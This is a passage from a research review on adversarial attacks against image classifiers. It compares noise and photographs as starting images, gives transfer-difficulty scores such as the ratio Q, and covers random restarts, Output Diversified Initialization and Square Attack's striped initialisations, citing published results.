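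The paper's training method, GOOD, also comes with proofs. For its strictest CIFAR-10 version, no attack within the budget can bring the AUC for the tested uniform noise below 99.0%. A failed attack usually leaves open the possibility that a better one would have worked, but this proof rules that out, so uniform noise is a bad starting point for attacking this network. By comparison, an attack starting from CIFAR-100 photographs lowered the AUC from an already low 70.0% to 54.7%.

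Proofs are valuable here because a gradient attack on an unfamiliar image can fail even when the classifier is not robust. A good classifier has to respond to changes in familiar photographs, so its output is unlikely to be constant around them. Around an unfamiliar image, every neuron in some layer may output zero, which leaves the attack without a gradient. In the GOOD experiments on MNIST, the usual random first step of up to 0.3 often landed in such a flat area. The attacks therefore started within 0.01 of the source image, and also from a version of it with the highest contrast that the budget allowed. Each network was also attacked starting from the best images found against the other networks. Without these extra attempts, some weak detectors would have appeared robust.

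### Four robust networks and two kinds of noise

*Adversarial Robustness on In- and Out-Distribution Improves Explainability* has the clearest evidence that the order depends on the individual network. The table gives AUCs for CIFAR-10 networks after an attack with an L2 budget of 1, except in the last column, which gives the AUC for uniform noise before the attack. Smoothed noise is blurred random noise.

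| Network | CIFAR-100 photographs | Classroom photographs | Smoothed noise | Uniform noise | Uniform noise, no attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 9.4% | 95.0% |
| Adversarial training, L2 0.5, pretrained | 47.9% | 52.0% | 62.9% | 20.7% | 46.1% |
| Adversarial training, L2 0.5, retrained | 48.5% | 52.8% | 67.9% | 62.0% | 83.2% |
| Adversarial training, L2 0.25 | 31.8% | 36.5% | 38.8% | 67.8% | 94.6% |
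| RATIO, L2 0.25 | 73.0% | 89.1% | 89.4% | 99.8% | 99.9% |

Uniform noise was by far the attacker's best starting image on the second network and the worst on the fourth. The second and third networks were both adversarially trained with an L2 budget of 0.5, but the third handled unfamiliar images better, which the researchers credit to stronger data augmentation (random changes to the training pictures). Starting from photographs gave nearly the same AUC on these two networks, but starting from uniform noise gave 20.7% on one and 62.0% on the other.

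Much of this difference existed before any attack. The second network was already more confident about uniform noise than about real CIFAR-10 photographs more than half of the time, so the attack had little to add. Testing the unaltered starting images takes little compute, and among the four robust networks it would have identified the one most vulnerable to attacks starting from uniform noise. It would have been misleading for the network with standard training, whose AUC for uniform noise fell from 95.0% before the attack to 9.4% after it.

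The kind of noise also matters. On the second network, uniform noise was the best of the four starts in the table and smoothed noise was the worst. Sehwag and colleagues used a third kind, unblurred Gaussian noise, and their high success rate with it may not carry over.

### Training on unfamiliar images

If adversarial training protects only the neighbourhood of its training images, an obvious remedy is to add other images. Sehwag and colleagues gave their CIFAR-10 network an extra "background" class of 5,000 pictures from one other collection, and trained it on attacked versions of those pictures too. To succeed, an attack then had to avoid the background class and reach its target.

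Training the network with 5,000 ImageNet photographs reduced the success rate at a budget of 8 from 44.9% to 7.4% for attacks that started from other ImageNet photographs. Gaussian noise went from the best starting point to the worst, with success falling from 88.6% to 0%, although the network had seen no noise in training. Success from CIFAR-10's own photographs hardly changed, going from 22.9% to 21.2%.

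This protection varied with the attack budget and the images used in the background class. With VOC12 photographs, the success rate of attacks starting from noise fell to 24.0% at a budget of 8 but was back at 100% at 16. With MNIST digits, it fell only to 72.2% at 8. Accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 images fell modestly, by at most 1% with one added collection and 3.1% with four.

RATIO, in the last row of the table above, uses a similar idea. It combines ordinary adversarial training with training on attacked photographs that belong to none of the classes, teaching the network to give every class equal confidence on them. Uniform noise was also a nearly useless starting image for attacks on RATIO, even though its training didn't include noise.

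*Towards neural networks that provably know when they don't know* (2019) compares a network trained on attacked uniform noise with one trained on attacked photographs. The network trained on noise did worse when the test attack started from uniform noise. The paper attributes this to the use of different distance measures in training and testing, which let the test attack reach images that training had not covered. A defence therefore depends on the shape of the region allowed around the starting image, as well as on the kind of starting image.

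*Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training* (2019) proposes another approach, which is to make the network less confident as an image moves away from the training data. A system can then reject attacked images for their low confidence. The method trains only on attacks with an L∞ limit but also improves robustness to "distal" adversarial examples. *Perturbing Across the Feature Hierarchy to Improve Standard and Strict Blackbox Attack* (2020) uses this term for images optimised from random noise towards a target class.

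### Newer robust classifiers

Nobody appears to have repeated the comparison between noise and photographs on robust classifiers from 2025 and 2026. Recent work confirms that protection around familiar images isn't enough. *HALO* (2025) illustrates this with a two-dimensional toy problem that has two classes and two areas of outliers. A perfect solution exists, but *HALO* argues that a model needs to train on attacked examples of both the classes and the outliers to detect outliers robustly. *Sharpness-Aware Geometric Defense for Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (2025) also treats attacks on familiar and unfamiliar images as a continuing problem for detectors.

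Detectors have improved but are still vulnerable to attack. *RODEO* (2025) tests a detector that learns one CIFAR-10 class and must flag the other nine. The detector's average AUC was 87.4% without an attack, 70.2% after 1,000 steps of PGD and 69.3% after AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks. The test used only photographs, so it doesn't show how other kinds of starting image compare.

The best recent evidence about noise comes from Salvatore and colleagues, who searched without a distance limit. On adversarially trained networks, their searches from noise needed a squared L2 distance of about 600 to reach the hardest classes. A budget of 8 on a CIFAR-10 image allows at most 3,072 × (8/255)², or about 3. The searches weren't designed to find the shortest route, and an image that merely gets the target label may be much closer, but a 200-fold gap makes it unlikely that a budget of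 8 would often be enough for those classes. Noise was also no closer than photographs to the one class they approached from both. The large lead that noise had on Sehwag and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network may therefore be specific to that network and others like it, rather than a result of adversarial training in general.

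## Do some photographs make better starting images than others?

Some photographs are much easier to attack than others when the result must stay close to the photograph. In *Selection of Source Images Heavily Influences the Effectiveness of Adversarial Attacks*, Ozbulak, Anzaku and colleagues (2021) ran the same attacks on 19,025 ImageNet photographs. For one attack and one pair of models, the success rate was 27.5% for the photographs with the clearest labels and 72.8% for those with the most ambiguous labels. The result of comparing photographs with noise therefore depends on which photographs the experimenter picks.

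### 19,025 photographs and seven models

Ozbulak and colleagues began with the 50,000 photographs in ImageNet's validation set and kept those that seven models all labelled correctly. The models ranged from AlexNet to two vision transformers, ViT-B and the larger ViT-L. Without this filter, a photograph that a model already mislabelled would have counted as a successful attack before anything was done to it.

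An attack counted as successful if it transferred, meaning that an adversarial image made against one model also fooled another. Attackers rely on transfer when they can't see inside the model they want to fool. The target on the first model was a random wrong class, but any wrong label from the second model counted.

Two of the three attacks were PGD and MI-FGSM, a similar method that adds momentum, so each step partly continues in the direction of earlier ones. Both ran for 50 steps with a large perturbation budget of 38 on the 0 to 255 scale. The third, Carlini and Wagner's attack, looks for a successful perturbation with a small L2 distance.

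Seven models make 42 ordered pairs, so each photograph had 42 chances to transfer under each attack. On average across the attacks, 1,743 photographs transferred more than 25 times and 585 transferred fewer than five times. Success also varied widely by attack, with MI-FGSM succeeding in about 67% of its chances, PGD in 22% and Carlini and Wagner's attack in 14%.

Many photographs were misclassified without an attack. Ozbulak and colleagues added uniform noise, added Gaussian noise, or made the whole picture lighter or darker (which they call a change in contrast), within the same limit of 38. This changed the label of 9,615 photographs, about half, for at least one of the seven models. It doesn't mean that ordinary noise fools a typical model half of the time, because a single wrong answer from any model counted, and they tried several draws of noise and dozens of brightness levels on each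 photograph. But adversarial images made from these photographs transferred far more often than those made from the rest.

### How much of the variation is luck?

Researchers who attack ImageNet models often use about 1,000 photographs, because attacking the whole dataset takes too much computing. Ozbulak and colleagues tested how much the choice of photographs could affect a result. They drew 1,000 of their photographs at random, calculated the transfer rate and repeated this 10,000 times. They report that the highest and lowest rates were up to 12.5 percentage points apart, although their detailed results include a few slightly larger gaps. For PGD images made on ViT-B and tested on ViT-L, the rate ranged from 38.7% to 51.2%, with an average of 44.7%.

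Chance alone would produce nearly all of that gap, even if nobody could tell in advance which photographs were easy. A rate of 44.7% measured on 1,000 photographs has a standard error of 1.6 percentage points, and the highest and lowest rates from 10,000 random draws typically differ by about 7.7 standard errors, or 12 points. A researcher who draws 1,000 photographs once will usually get a rate within about 3 points of the average.

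The repeated draws are therefore weak evidence that photographs differ in a predictable way. Better evidence comes from a score that Ozbulak and colleagues calculated before the attack.

### The ratio Q

The score, Q, is the second-highest class probability divided by the highest:

Q = p₍₂₎ / p₍₁₎

Suppose a classifier gives one photograph 90% for "tabby cat" and 4.5% for "lynx". The photograph's Q is 0.05. A second photograph gets 50% for "tabby cat" and 40% for "lynx", so its Q is 0.8. The classifier labels both correctly, but the top two labels for the second photograph are nearly tied.

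Q differs from plain confidence because it also depends on the probability of the second most likely class. If a third photograph got 50% for "tabby cat" and no more than 1% for any other class, its confidence would match the second photograph's, but its Q would be at most 0.02.

Ozbulak and colleagues sorted the photographs by Q and repeated the random draws within the lowest and highest tenths. The table gives average transfer rates for PGD.

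| Made on | Tested on | Lowest tenth by Q | All photographs | Highest tenth by Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L | ViT-B | 52.6% | 67.2% | 86.0% |
| ViT-B | ViT-L | 27.5% | 44.7% | 72.8% |
| DenseNet-121 | ResNet-50 | 7.4% | 29.4% | 69.2% |
| AlexNet | SqueezeNet | 5.6% | 47.8% | 94.0% |
| ViT-L | AlexNet | 1.7% | 34.2% | 88.2% |

These differences are too large to be luck. Between the two transformers, a high Q raised the success rate by a factor of about 1.6 in one direction and 2.6 in the other. Adversarial images made on ViT-L almost always failed to fool AlexNet when Q was low, but usually fooled it when Q was high. High-Q photographs also needed smaller changes. From ViT-B to ViT-L, successful PGD perturbations had an average L2 size of 4.98 for photographs in the highest tenth by Q and 7.14 for those in the lowest, on a 0 to 1 pixel scale.

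Q is still only a moderate predictor for an individual photograph. For PGD, it had a correlation of 0.58 with the number of successful transfers and −0.64 with the L2 perturbation needed. Subtracting the highest probability from 1 did about as well, with correlations of 0.61 and −0.60.

Ozbulak and colleagues suggest leaving out photographs with extreme values of Q to make experiments more consistent. When they dropped the top and bottom quarters, the gap between draws shrank from 12.5 points to 7.6. Random sampling doesn't easily explain this, because the remaining photographs still had an average transfer rate of 42.0% and chance alone should have given a gap of about 11 points. But removing extreme photographs also makes the test set less varied, which is a drawback when measuring how an attack performs on ordinary pictures.

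### Why a start near a boundary is easier to move

A decision boundary is the set of images where two classes tie for the highest score. An untargeted attack succeeds when it pushes the image across one. Softmax turns a difference between logits into a ratio of probabilities, so Q measures how close the photograph is to a tie. The gap between the two highest logits is −ln Q, which is 3.0 for the first cat photograph and 0.22 for the second.

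The attacker has to close this gap. Suppose that changing every pixel value by 1 on the 0 to 255 scale, up or down as best helps the attack, narrows the gap by 0.2. The first photograph then needs a change of 15 per pixel value and the second about 1.1, so if the limit is 8, the attack succeeds only on the second.

But the slope can differ between photographs. If the same change narrows the gap by 0.4 for the first photograph and 0.02 for the second, the first needs a change of 7.5 and the second needs about 11. The attack now succeeds only on the first, despite its lower Q. *Margin and Consistency Supervision for Calibrated and Robust Vision Models* (2026) gives a general theorem in which the distance an image can safely move depends on the logit gap divided by the local steepness.

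The more similar the slopes are, the better the gap alone works as a guide. In *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free*, Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues (2024) compared the logit gap with the estimated distance to the nearest boundary for 10,000 test images. The two measures ranked images similarly, with correlations of up to 0.86, on all the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 models they tested except two CIFAR-10 models. Q would rank the images in the reverse order of the logit gap, so the same results apply to it. According to *Augmentation-Guided Adversarial Training via Local Stability-Based Sample Selection* (2026), the gap is also a common way to choose which training images to attack during adversarial training.

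Raina and Gales (2023), in *Identifying Adversarially Attackable and Robust Samples*, are more sceptical about using a classifier's uncertainty. They measured the smallest perturbation of each photograph that fooled undefended CIFAR models, then trained small networks to predict which photographs would be easy or hard to attack on a model not used in their training. They scored the predictions with F1, which penalises both missed cases and false alarms and equals 1 for a perfect predictor. On CIFAR-100, the trained predictor was slightly better than the attacked model's confidence at finding easy photographs (0.874 versus 0.845) and much better at finding hard ones (0.385 versus 0.134). On CIFAR-10, confidence was slightly better at both.

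Raina and Gales call uncertainty "an inadequate proxy" for distance to a boundary. That seems too strong for easy photographs, which confidence identified well. Ozbulak and colleagues also found that Q identified easy photographs more reliably than hard ones.

Photographs that are hard to attack with one method are mostly hard to attack with others. Raina and Gales ranked photographs by the size of the perturbation that the fast gradient sign method needed, then repeated this with five other attacks, including PGD. The rank correlations were between about 0.82 and 0.95. Difficulty therefore seems to depend mainly on the photograph and the model, and only a little on the attack.

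Xu, Wang and Lu (2026), in *Can Attack Difficulty Be Characterized Before Optimization?*, study attacks that hide pedestrians from an object detector. They estimate each photograph's difficulty from how far the detector's confidence is above its threshold, how steeply that confidence falls as the image is altered, and how the slope changes. Giving harder photographs more attack steps raised the success rate by up to 5.78% on a collection of driving scenes. Detectors have to locate objects as well as name them, so the gain may not be the same size for classifiers.

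### What easy photographs look like

All these scores require a model, but *OTI* (Liang, Liu and Pun, 2026) estimates how hard a photograph is to attack from the picture itself. It finds the main object and adds up the strength of the edges and texture inside it. A harp that fills the frame scores high, while a small harp or a blurry fish in murky water scores low. Low-scoring photographs should be easier to attack because they give the classifier less information, which puts them closer to a decision boundary.

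Liang and colleagues ranked the 50,000 ImageNet validation photographs this way and tested how well attacks transferred with a budget of 10. The average success rate was 13.39% higher for the lowest-scoring tenth than for photographs chosen at random. For targeted attacks with a budget of 16, the gain was 6.79%.

Part of the untargeted gain may have nothing to do with the attack. Liang and colleagues count every wrong label after the attack as a success, and their formula doesn't exclude photographs that the model already mislabelled. Models probably mislabel small, faint objects more often even without an attack. The targeted result is less open to this objection, since an existing mistake would rarely match the attacker's target.

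Their score isn't enough to determine how photographs compare with noise. A noise image has plenty of texture but no main object, and a blank image has neither.

### Success on the attacked model

A photograph can be easy to attack directly even if the adversarial images made from it transfer badly to other models. Ozbulak and colleagues focused on transfer because they considered adversarial images trivial to make when the attacker has full access. For example, direct attacks with a budget of 8 almost always succeeded on Sehwag and colleagues' undefended CIFAR-10 network. The 27.5% and 72.8% figures are therefore a poor guide to how often PGD fools the model it was run on.

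An adversarial image can fail to fool other models because the attack exploits a quirk of the model it was made for. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) describes targeted PGD attacks on a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10. With small perturbations, a sizable share of the images that fooled this model were unlikely to fool others. Larger perturbations more often used patterns that other models also respond to.

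Even when nearly every direct attack succeeds, the photograph can affect how many queries an attack needs. *Hybrid Batch Attacks* (Suya, Chi and colleagues, 2019) studied attackers who pay for each query and can choose which photographs to attack first. One experiment used 100 ImageNet photographs, a perturbation budget of about 13 and the least likely class as the target. The attack, which estimated gradients from the classifier's scores, eventually succeeded on all 100. It took 14,828 queries on average, but only 1,522 for the easiest tenth of the photographs that needed a search.

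An attacker can save these queries only by identifying the easy photographs in advance. Suya and colleagues ranked photographs by a loss calculated from the classifier's output before the attack. For an untargeted attack on a correctly labelled photograph, this loss is −ln Q, so ranking by it is the same as ranking by Q. For a targeted attack, the loss compares the target class with the strongest other class.

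The next table shows how many queries a second score-based attack, AutoZOOM, needed when it started from the original photographs. The "best possible" order uses the number of queries each photograph actually needed, which a real attacker wouldn't know.

| Model and attack | Successes wanted | Random order | Ranked by loss | Best possible order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarially trained CIFAR-10, untargeted | 10 of 1,000 | 25,005 | 1,070 | 34 |
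| Adversarially trained CIFAR-10, untargeted | 100 of 1,000 | 261,883 | 3,502 | 2,002 |
| Undefended ImageNet, targeted | 1 of 100 | 22,178 | 32,490 | 7,492 |
| Undefended ImageNet, targeted | 10 of 100 | 421,365 | 257,594 | 114,832 |

On CIFAR-10, ranking the photographs reduced the number of queries needed for the first ten successful attacks by 96%, to 1,070. Most of those queries presumably went to submitting each of the 1,000 photographs once to calculate its loss.

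The ranking was much less useful on ImageNet, where it increased the number of queries needed for the first success but reduced the number needed for the first ten by 39%. Suya and colleagues suspect that ImageNet models fit natural photographs too closely for the initial loss to be informative. The choice of the least likely class as the target may also have contributed. Every photograph starts far from that class, so how steeply the loss falls during the attack could matter more than the initial gap.

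Results on ImageNet were better when the attacker first attacked local models and then submitted the most promising images to the real classifier. The first success took 28 queries on average, compared with 15,046 when the images were tried in random order. The reduction came from finding the few images that fooled the real classifier without further changes, so it doesn't mean that a full search can take only 28 queries.

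### A few photographs against a few noise images

Suppose an experimenter attacks ten random photographs and ten noise images, and both kinds have a true success rate of 44.7%. The standard error of the difference between the two measured rates is 22 percentage points, so six successes against three would be very little evidence that the two kinds differ. The standard error falls to 7 points with 100 of each and to 2.2 points with 1,000 of each. These figures assume that the outcomes for different images are independent, which may be too optimistic for noise if the classifier treats all noise images similarly.

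Using more images won't correct a biased selection. Someone picking photographs by hand will probably prefer large, sharp, easily recognised objects, which tend to be the hardest to attack. At the rates for PGD from ViT-B to ViT-L, ten photographs from the lowest tenth by Q would give about three successes, and ten from the highest tenth would give about seven. If five of the ten noise images succeeded, noise would look better than photographs in the first case and worse in the second.

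Drawing the photographs at random avoids this bias, and reporting their Q values would show whether the set was unusually easy or hard. An experimenter can also calculate Q for noise and blank images and compare these images with photographs that have similar values. If the advantage that noise had on Sehwag and colleagues' adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network then disappeared, closeness to a boundary would explain that advantage better than any property specific to noise. None of these studies made that comparison.

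## Does it matter where around a fixed photograph the search begins?

When the source photograph is fixed, the choice of first perturbation usually affects how fast an attack succeeds more than whether it succeeds. The main exception is when the classifier's gradients are flat or misleading near the photograph. Repeating the attack from other starting points can then succeed against a model that had looked robust. On one such model, accuracy under attack fell from 62.4% to 4.1% when the attacker tried 10,000 random starts instead of one.

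### Why the photograph can be a poor first point

The simplest place to start is the unaltered photograph. A gradient attack that begins there depends on the slope of the loss at that exact point, and that slope can be useless even if an adversarial image is close by.

Extreme confidence in the correct class can leave the attack with no gradient to follow. The slope of the cross-entropy loss with respect to each wrong class's logit equals the classifier's confidence in that class. If the correct logit exceeds all the others by more than about 104, ordinary 32-bit arithmetic rounds those confidences to zero, and the gradient vanishes. Carlini and colleagues point out that saturated activation functions inside the network can also make gradients vanish. A different starting point helps only if the loss is less flat there. Otherwise the attacker needs another loss function, such as one that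 compares logits directly.

The gradient can also point in an unhelpful direction. Carlini and colleagues give the example of weak adversarial training against the fast gradient sign method, an attack that takes a single step from the photograph. This training can distort the loss around each photograph so that the gradient there no longer leads to an adversarial image, even though such images still exist within the budget. Researchers call this gradient masking.

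Even when the gradient is accurate, following it can lead to an image that doesn't fool the classifier. Suppose an attacker can only brighten or darken a whole photograph, by up to 8. The attack succeeds when the margin, which is the highest wrong logit minus the correct one, is above zero. Suppose the margin has one peak of −1 at a brightness change of +3 and another of 2 at a change of −6, with a dip between them at a change of −2. From the unaltered photograph, gradient ascent climbs to the peak at +3 and fails. From a random brightness change between −8 and 8, it reaches the higher peak whenever the starting change is below −2, which happens 6 times in 16.

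### Restarting from random points

PGD with random restarts works like this:

1. Draw a random starting point within the budget around the photograph.
2. Run PGD from there for a fixed number of steps.
3. Stop if the label has changed. Otherwise, return to step 1 and draw a new point.

The attack counts as a success if any run works, so extra runs can't lower the success rate. But they take more computing time, because ten runs require up to ten times as many steps as one.

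If every run succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in k runs is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

In the brightness example, p is 37.5%. Five runs would succeed 90.5% of the time and ten runs 99.1%.

This formula works for a single photograph, because each run draws its own random numbers. It can be badly wrong when p is an average over many photographs. If one run fails on a photograph, the next will probably fail too, so the outcomes are not independent across the test set. In the extreme case, PGD always succeeds on half of the photographs and never on the rest, and the average success rate stays at 50% however many restarts are used.

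The error can be large. Andriushchenko and colleagues ran PGD with an L2 budget of 2.5 (on a 0 to 1 pixel scale) against an MNIST network. After one run, the network still classified 69.2% of the digits correctly. If the runs had been independent with that failure rate, accuracy would have fallen to 2.5% after ten runs and practically zero after 100. Instead, it fell to 51.3% after ten runs and 36.0% after 100.

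That is still an unusually large gain from restarts. The network had been adversarially trained with an L∞ limit, which masks its gradients against L2 attacks. Square Attack, which uses no gradients, reduced accuracy to 2.4% in a single run, so most of the digits that survived 100 runs of PGD were still vulnerable.

Restarts mattered even more against two defences related to adversarial logit pairing, the defence that Sehwag and colleagues tested. Clean logit pairing trains a network to give similar logits to pairs of ordinary pictures, and logit squeezing penalises large logits. The table gives accuracy under attack, with L∞ budgets of 0.3 for MNIST and 16/255 for CIFAR-10. PGD used 10,000 restarts on MNIST and 100 on CIFAR-10.

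| Network | PGD, one run | PGD, many restarts | Square Attack, one run |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, clean logit pairing | 62.4% | 4.1% | 6.1% |
| MNIST, logit squeezing | 70.6% | 5.0% | 2.6% |
| CIFAR-10, clean logit pairing | 2.8% | 0.0% | 0.2% |
| CIFAR-10, logit squeezing | 27.0% | 1.7% | 7.2% |

A tester who ran PGD once on the second network would have reported an accuracy of 70.6%, about 14 times the accuracy measured after many restarts. Square Attack exposed the weakness with far less computation than 10,000 restarts.

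In 2019, Carlini and colleagues advised starting from a random offset at least once to check that it doesn't change the results much, though they didn't think this was necessary every time. They noted that random offsets can reduce the distortion an attack needs by 10%, and that earlier work had found it effective to use at least 10 random starting points.

If perturbations become 10% smaller, the gain in success rate depends on how many photographs were just over the budget, and it need not be 10%. With a budget of 8, a photograph that needed a change of 8.5 would now need 7.65, so the attack would succeed. The outcome would not change for a photograph that needed 5, where the attack already succeeded, or for one that needed 12, which would still need more than 8.

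Carlini and colleagues also recommend doubling the number of steps to see whether the success rate rises. If it does, the attack hadn't finished, and any comparison of starting points partly reflects how quickly the attack works from each one.

### Why random starts are so similar

Random starts can have very different pixel values yet produce almost the same output. In the earlier example of a linear classifier, the best attack within a budget of 8/255 raised the target's margin by 9.6. Uniform noise with the same budget typically changes that margin by only about 0.1, because thousands of random changes mostly cancel out. For n pixel values with weights of equal size, the best attack changes the margin √(3n) times as much as typical noise does, which is 96 times for a CIFAR-10 image and 672 times for a 224 × 224 colour photograph.

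Tashiro, Song and Ermon (2020), in *Output Diversified Initialization for Adversarial Attacks*, found the same problem on a real network, an adversarially trained ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10. They compared ten random starts for each of 100 photographs, with a budget of 8. Two starts for the same photograph were 1.42 apart in L2 distance on average, but their logits were only 0.38 apart. The gradients at the two starts had a cosine similarity of 0.90, where 1 means the same direction. By the end of the attack, the similarity had risen to 0.94.

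So the runs mostly followed similar routes to similar images. Tashiro and colleagues tried 100 random starts for one photograph. Nearly all the runs began with a margin of about −1, and most failed. Adversarial training makes such similar starting margins more likely, since it is meant to keep the output steady when the pixels change slightly.

### Spreading starts by the classifier's output

Tashiro and colleagues' solution, Output Diversified Initialization (ODI), chooses starting points that produce different logits. Each run begins with uniform noise as usual, then draws a random weight between −1 and 1 for every class. Two gradient steps increase the weighted sum of the logits:

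xₖ₊₁ = Π( xₖ + ε · sign(∇ₓ w·f(xₖ)) )

Here f(x) is the list of logits, w is the list of random weights, and Π keeps the image within the budget. PGD or another gradient attack then starts from the resulting image. Each restart uses new random weights.

Suppose the weights are 0.9 for "toaster", −0.8 for "tabby cat" and 0.1 for "bus". The two steps tend to raise the toaster logit and lower the cat logit, so an attack on a cat photograph starts closer to misclassification. Another draw might raise the cat logit and make the first part of the attack harder. This probably explains why ODI did worse than uniform noise when Tashiro and colleagues allowed only one run. With more restarts, ODI quickly overtook it.

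On the ResNet-18, ODI starts were 6.41 apart in logits, 17 times as far as uniform starts, and the cosine similarity of their gradients fell to 0.67. The finished images were only 1.09 apart in logits, still nearly twice the distance between images finished from uniform starts.

Tashiro and colleagues then attacked six defended CIFAR-10 models from 2019, again with a budget of 8. The table shows the share of test photographs that each model still classified correctly.

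| Defence | PGD, one run | PGD, random restarts | PGD, ODI restarts |
|---|---|---|---|
| UAT | 62.63% | 61.93% | 57.43% |
| RST | 61.17% | 60.77% | 59.93% |
| Feature scattering | 59.69% | 56.49% | 39.52% |
| Metric learning | 50.57% | 49.91% | 47.64% |
| Free adversarial training | 47.19% | 46.39% | 44.20% |
| YOPO | 47.70% | 47.07% | 45.09% |

Ordinary restarts lowered accuracy by 0.4 to 3.2 percentage points, and ODI lowered it by a further 0.8 to 17. The 17-point drop was on the model defended by feature scattering, and the further drop on the other five models was at most 4.5 points. Ordinary restarts also helped most against feature scattering. Tashiro and colleagues found that models that lost more accuracy to ordinary restarts tended to lose more to ODI as well, so a noticeable drop after a few ordinary restarts is a good reason to try a stronger attack.

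The gains were smaller in their other tests, which used 20 restarts for both methods. On an adversarially trained MNIST network, ODI lowered accuracy only from 90.31% to 90.06%. On an undefended ImageNet ResNet-50, it lowered accuracy from 55.9% to 53.7%, with a budget of 0.13 on the 0 to 255 scale. Tashiro and colleagues chose this tiny budget so that the two attacks would not both reduce accuracy to zero, as they probably would have with an ordinary budget.

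For targeted attacks, ODI raised the success rate from 30.9% to 36.5% on a defended ImageNet network but only from 23.67% to 23.87% on a CIFAR-10 network. Tashiro and colleagues suspect that varied outputs help more when there are 1,000 possible targets.

ODI's advantage in speed was clearer. On an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, a tuned version reduced accuracy to 43.99% in 3,200 steps per photograph. The best competing attack took 180,000 steps, about 56 times as many, to reach 44.03%. Some of that difference may have come from ODI's better-tuned step sizes, but an untuned version with 440 steps still reduced accuracy to 44.32%, slightly lower than the 44.51% a tuned PGD attack reached in 180,000 steps.

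ODI had mixed results with Carlini and Wagner's attack, which looks for the smallest successful L2 perturbation. For targeted attacks on the defended ImageNet network, the average perturbation was 17% smaller than with random starts, but on the MNIST network it was about 15% larger. Tashiro and colleagues attribute the MNIST result to masked gradients, since ODI needs useful gradients to find its starting points.

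### Starting from stripes

Masked gradients don't affect Square Attack, but it uses a query each time it tests a new image, so a good starting point can save money or help the attacker stay under a query limit.

The L∞ version of Square Attack starts by shifting each colour channel in each column by +ε or −ε at random, which takes 672 choices for a picture 224 pixels wide. Andriushchenko and colleagues chose these stripes because they had found convolutional networks particularly sensitive to them. The search then tries changes to squares, shifting each colour channel within a square by +ε or −ε. The first squares cover 5% of the picture, or about 50 × 50 pixels, and later ones are smaller. Nearly every pixel value therefore uses the full budget throughout the search.

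The experiment compared four kinds of starting perturbation on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, using an untargeted attack on an undefended ResNet-50. The attack had a budget of about 13 on the 0 to 255 scale and at most 10,000 queries per photograph.

| Starting perturbation | Failure rate | Average queries | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform random | 0.0% | 91 | 26 |
| Random squares | 0.0% | 90 | 20 |
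| Horizontal stripes | 0.0% | 83 | 18 |
| Vertical stripes | 0.0% | 73 | 11 |

The choice of start affected speed but not final success. Starting from vertical stripes took 20% fewer queries on average than starting from uniform noise, and the median was less than half as high. (Andriushchenko and colleagues give the improvement in the average as about 25%, which is how many more queries the uniform start took.) Ten repeats of a similar experiment with vertical stripes averaged 72 queries with a standard deviation of 2, so the 18-query difference between the two starts is unlikely to be due to chance.

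The median fell more than the average because stripes helped most with easy photographs. On VGG-16, another undefended network, the median was a single query, so the stripes alone fooled it on at least half of the photographs, before the search began.

The shape of the later changes mattered much more. When Andriushchenko and colleagues kept the striped start but changed scattered pixels instead of squares, the average number of queries rose from 73 to 339.

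Every start succeeded on every photograph, so this comparison couldn't have revealed an effect on final success. A comparison at a smaller budget might have revealed one. At 4/255, Square Attack failed on 0.3% of photographs for ResNet-50 and 5.4% for Inception v3, another ImageNet network, but Andriushchenko and colleagues don't report results for other starts at that budget.

The start mattered less in the L2 version. Average queries ranged from 616 for the standard start, a grid of localised patches, to 696 for Gaussian noise, with vertical stripes at 655. Gaussian noise had the lowest failure rate, at 0.4% compared with 0.7% for the grid. The averages include only successful attacks, so the three or so extra photographs on which Gaussian noise succeeded may have raised its average. Each attack was limited to 10,000 queries, so those photographs could account for up to about 30 of the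 80 extra queries.

### The same stripes with other searches

Roith, Bungert and Wacker (2026), in *Consensus-based optimization for closed-box adversarial attacks and a connection to evolution strategies*, reused the stripes with a different kind of search. Consensus-based optimisation keeps a group of candidate perturbations, usually 50 in their experiments. It averages the candidates, giving the most weight to those with the best loss, and pulls every candidate towards that average. It also adds random noise to each candidate, which shrinks as the candidate gets closer to the average.

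In one version, Roith and colleagues gave every candidate a fixed pattern of vertical stripes and searched for the sizes and positions of 50 squares placed on top. They also ran two related methods the same way: natural evolution strategies, which estimates a gradient from random samples, and consensus hopping, which samples new candidates around the weighted average. The attacks were untargeted, used ImageNet photographs, and again had a budget of about 13.

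On ResNet-50, consensus-based optimisation failed on 9.5% of photographs, natural evolution strategies on 17.2% and consensus hopping on 18.1%, while Square Attack failed on none. Starting with stripes therefore did not guarantee success. The first three searches were also more restricted than Square Attack, because the stripes stayed in place and the colour shift of each square was fixed in advance. When Roith and colleagues let consensus-based optimisation add new random squares during the search, its failure rate fell to 0.0% and its average number of queries to 96.

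When natural evolution strategies were used against VGG-16, the median successful attack took one query, so the stripes alone were often enough. But the average successful attack took 2,035 queries, and 14.9% of attacks failed, which shows how differently a start can affect easy and hard photographs. Roith and colleagues don't compare stripes with another start in their main results. They credit Andriushchenko and colleagues with the finding that stripes improve performance.

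### Starting sizes in an evolutionary attack

The start can also affect how visible the final perturbation is. *Attention-Guided Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Large-Scale Multiobjective Evolutionary Optimization* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2021) describes an attack that evolves 50 perturbations for 200 generations. It tries to lower the classifier's confidence in the correct label while keeping the L2 size of the change small, but sets no fixed limit on that size. To shorten the search, it changes only the parts of the picture that a second network's attention map highlights.

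Wang and colleagues multiply the random initial perturbations by a number α. In their example pictures, full-size initial perturbations left easily visible changes in the final image, while an α of 0.6 or 0.2 gave cleaner results. They chose 0.2 and warn that an extremely small α can lower the success rate. They give no success rates for the different values, so their evidence is stronger for the effect on visibility than for the effect on success.

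Perturbations that start large may stay large because an evolutionary search has too many pixel values to correct in 10,000 queries. An attack with a fixed limit on perturbation size, such as Square Attack, doesn't have this problem because it can perturb the image up to that limit from the first query.

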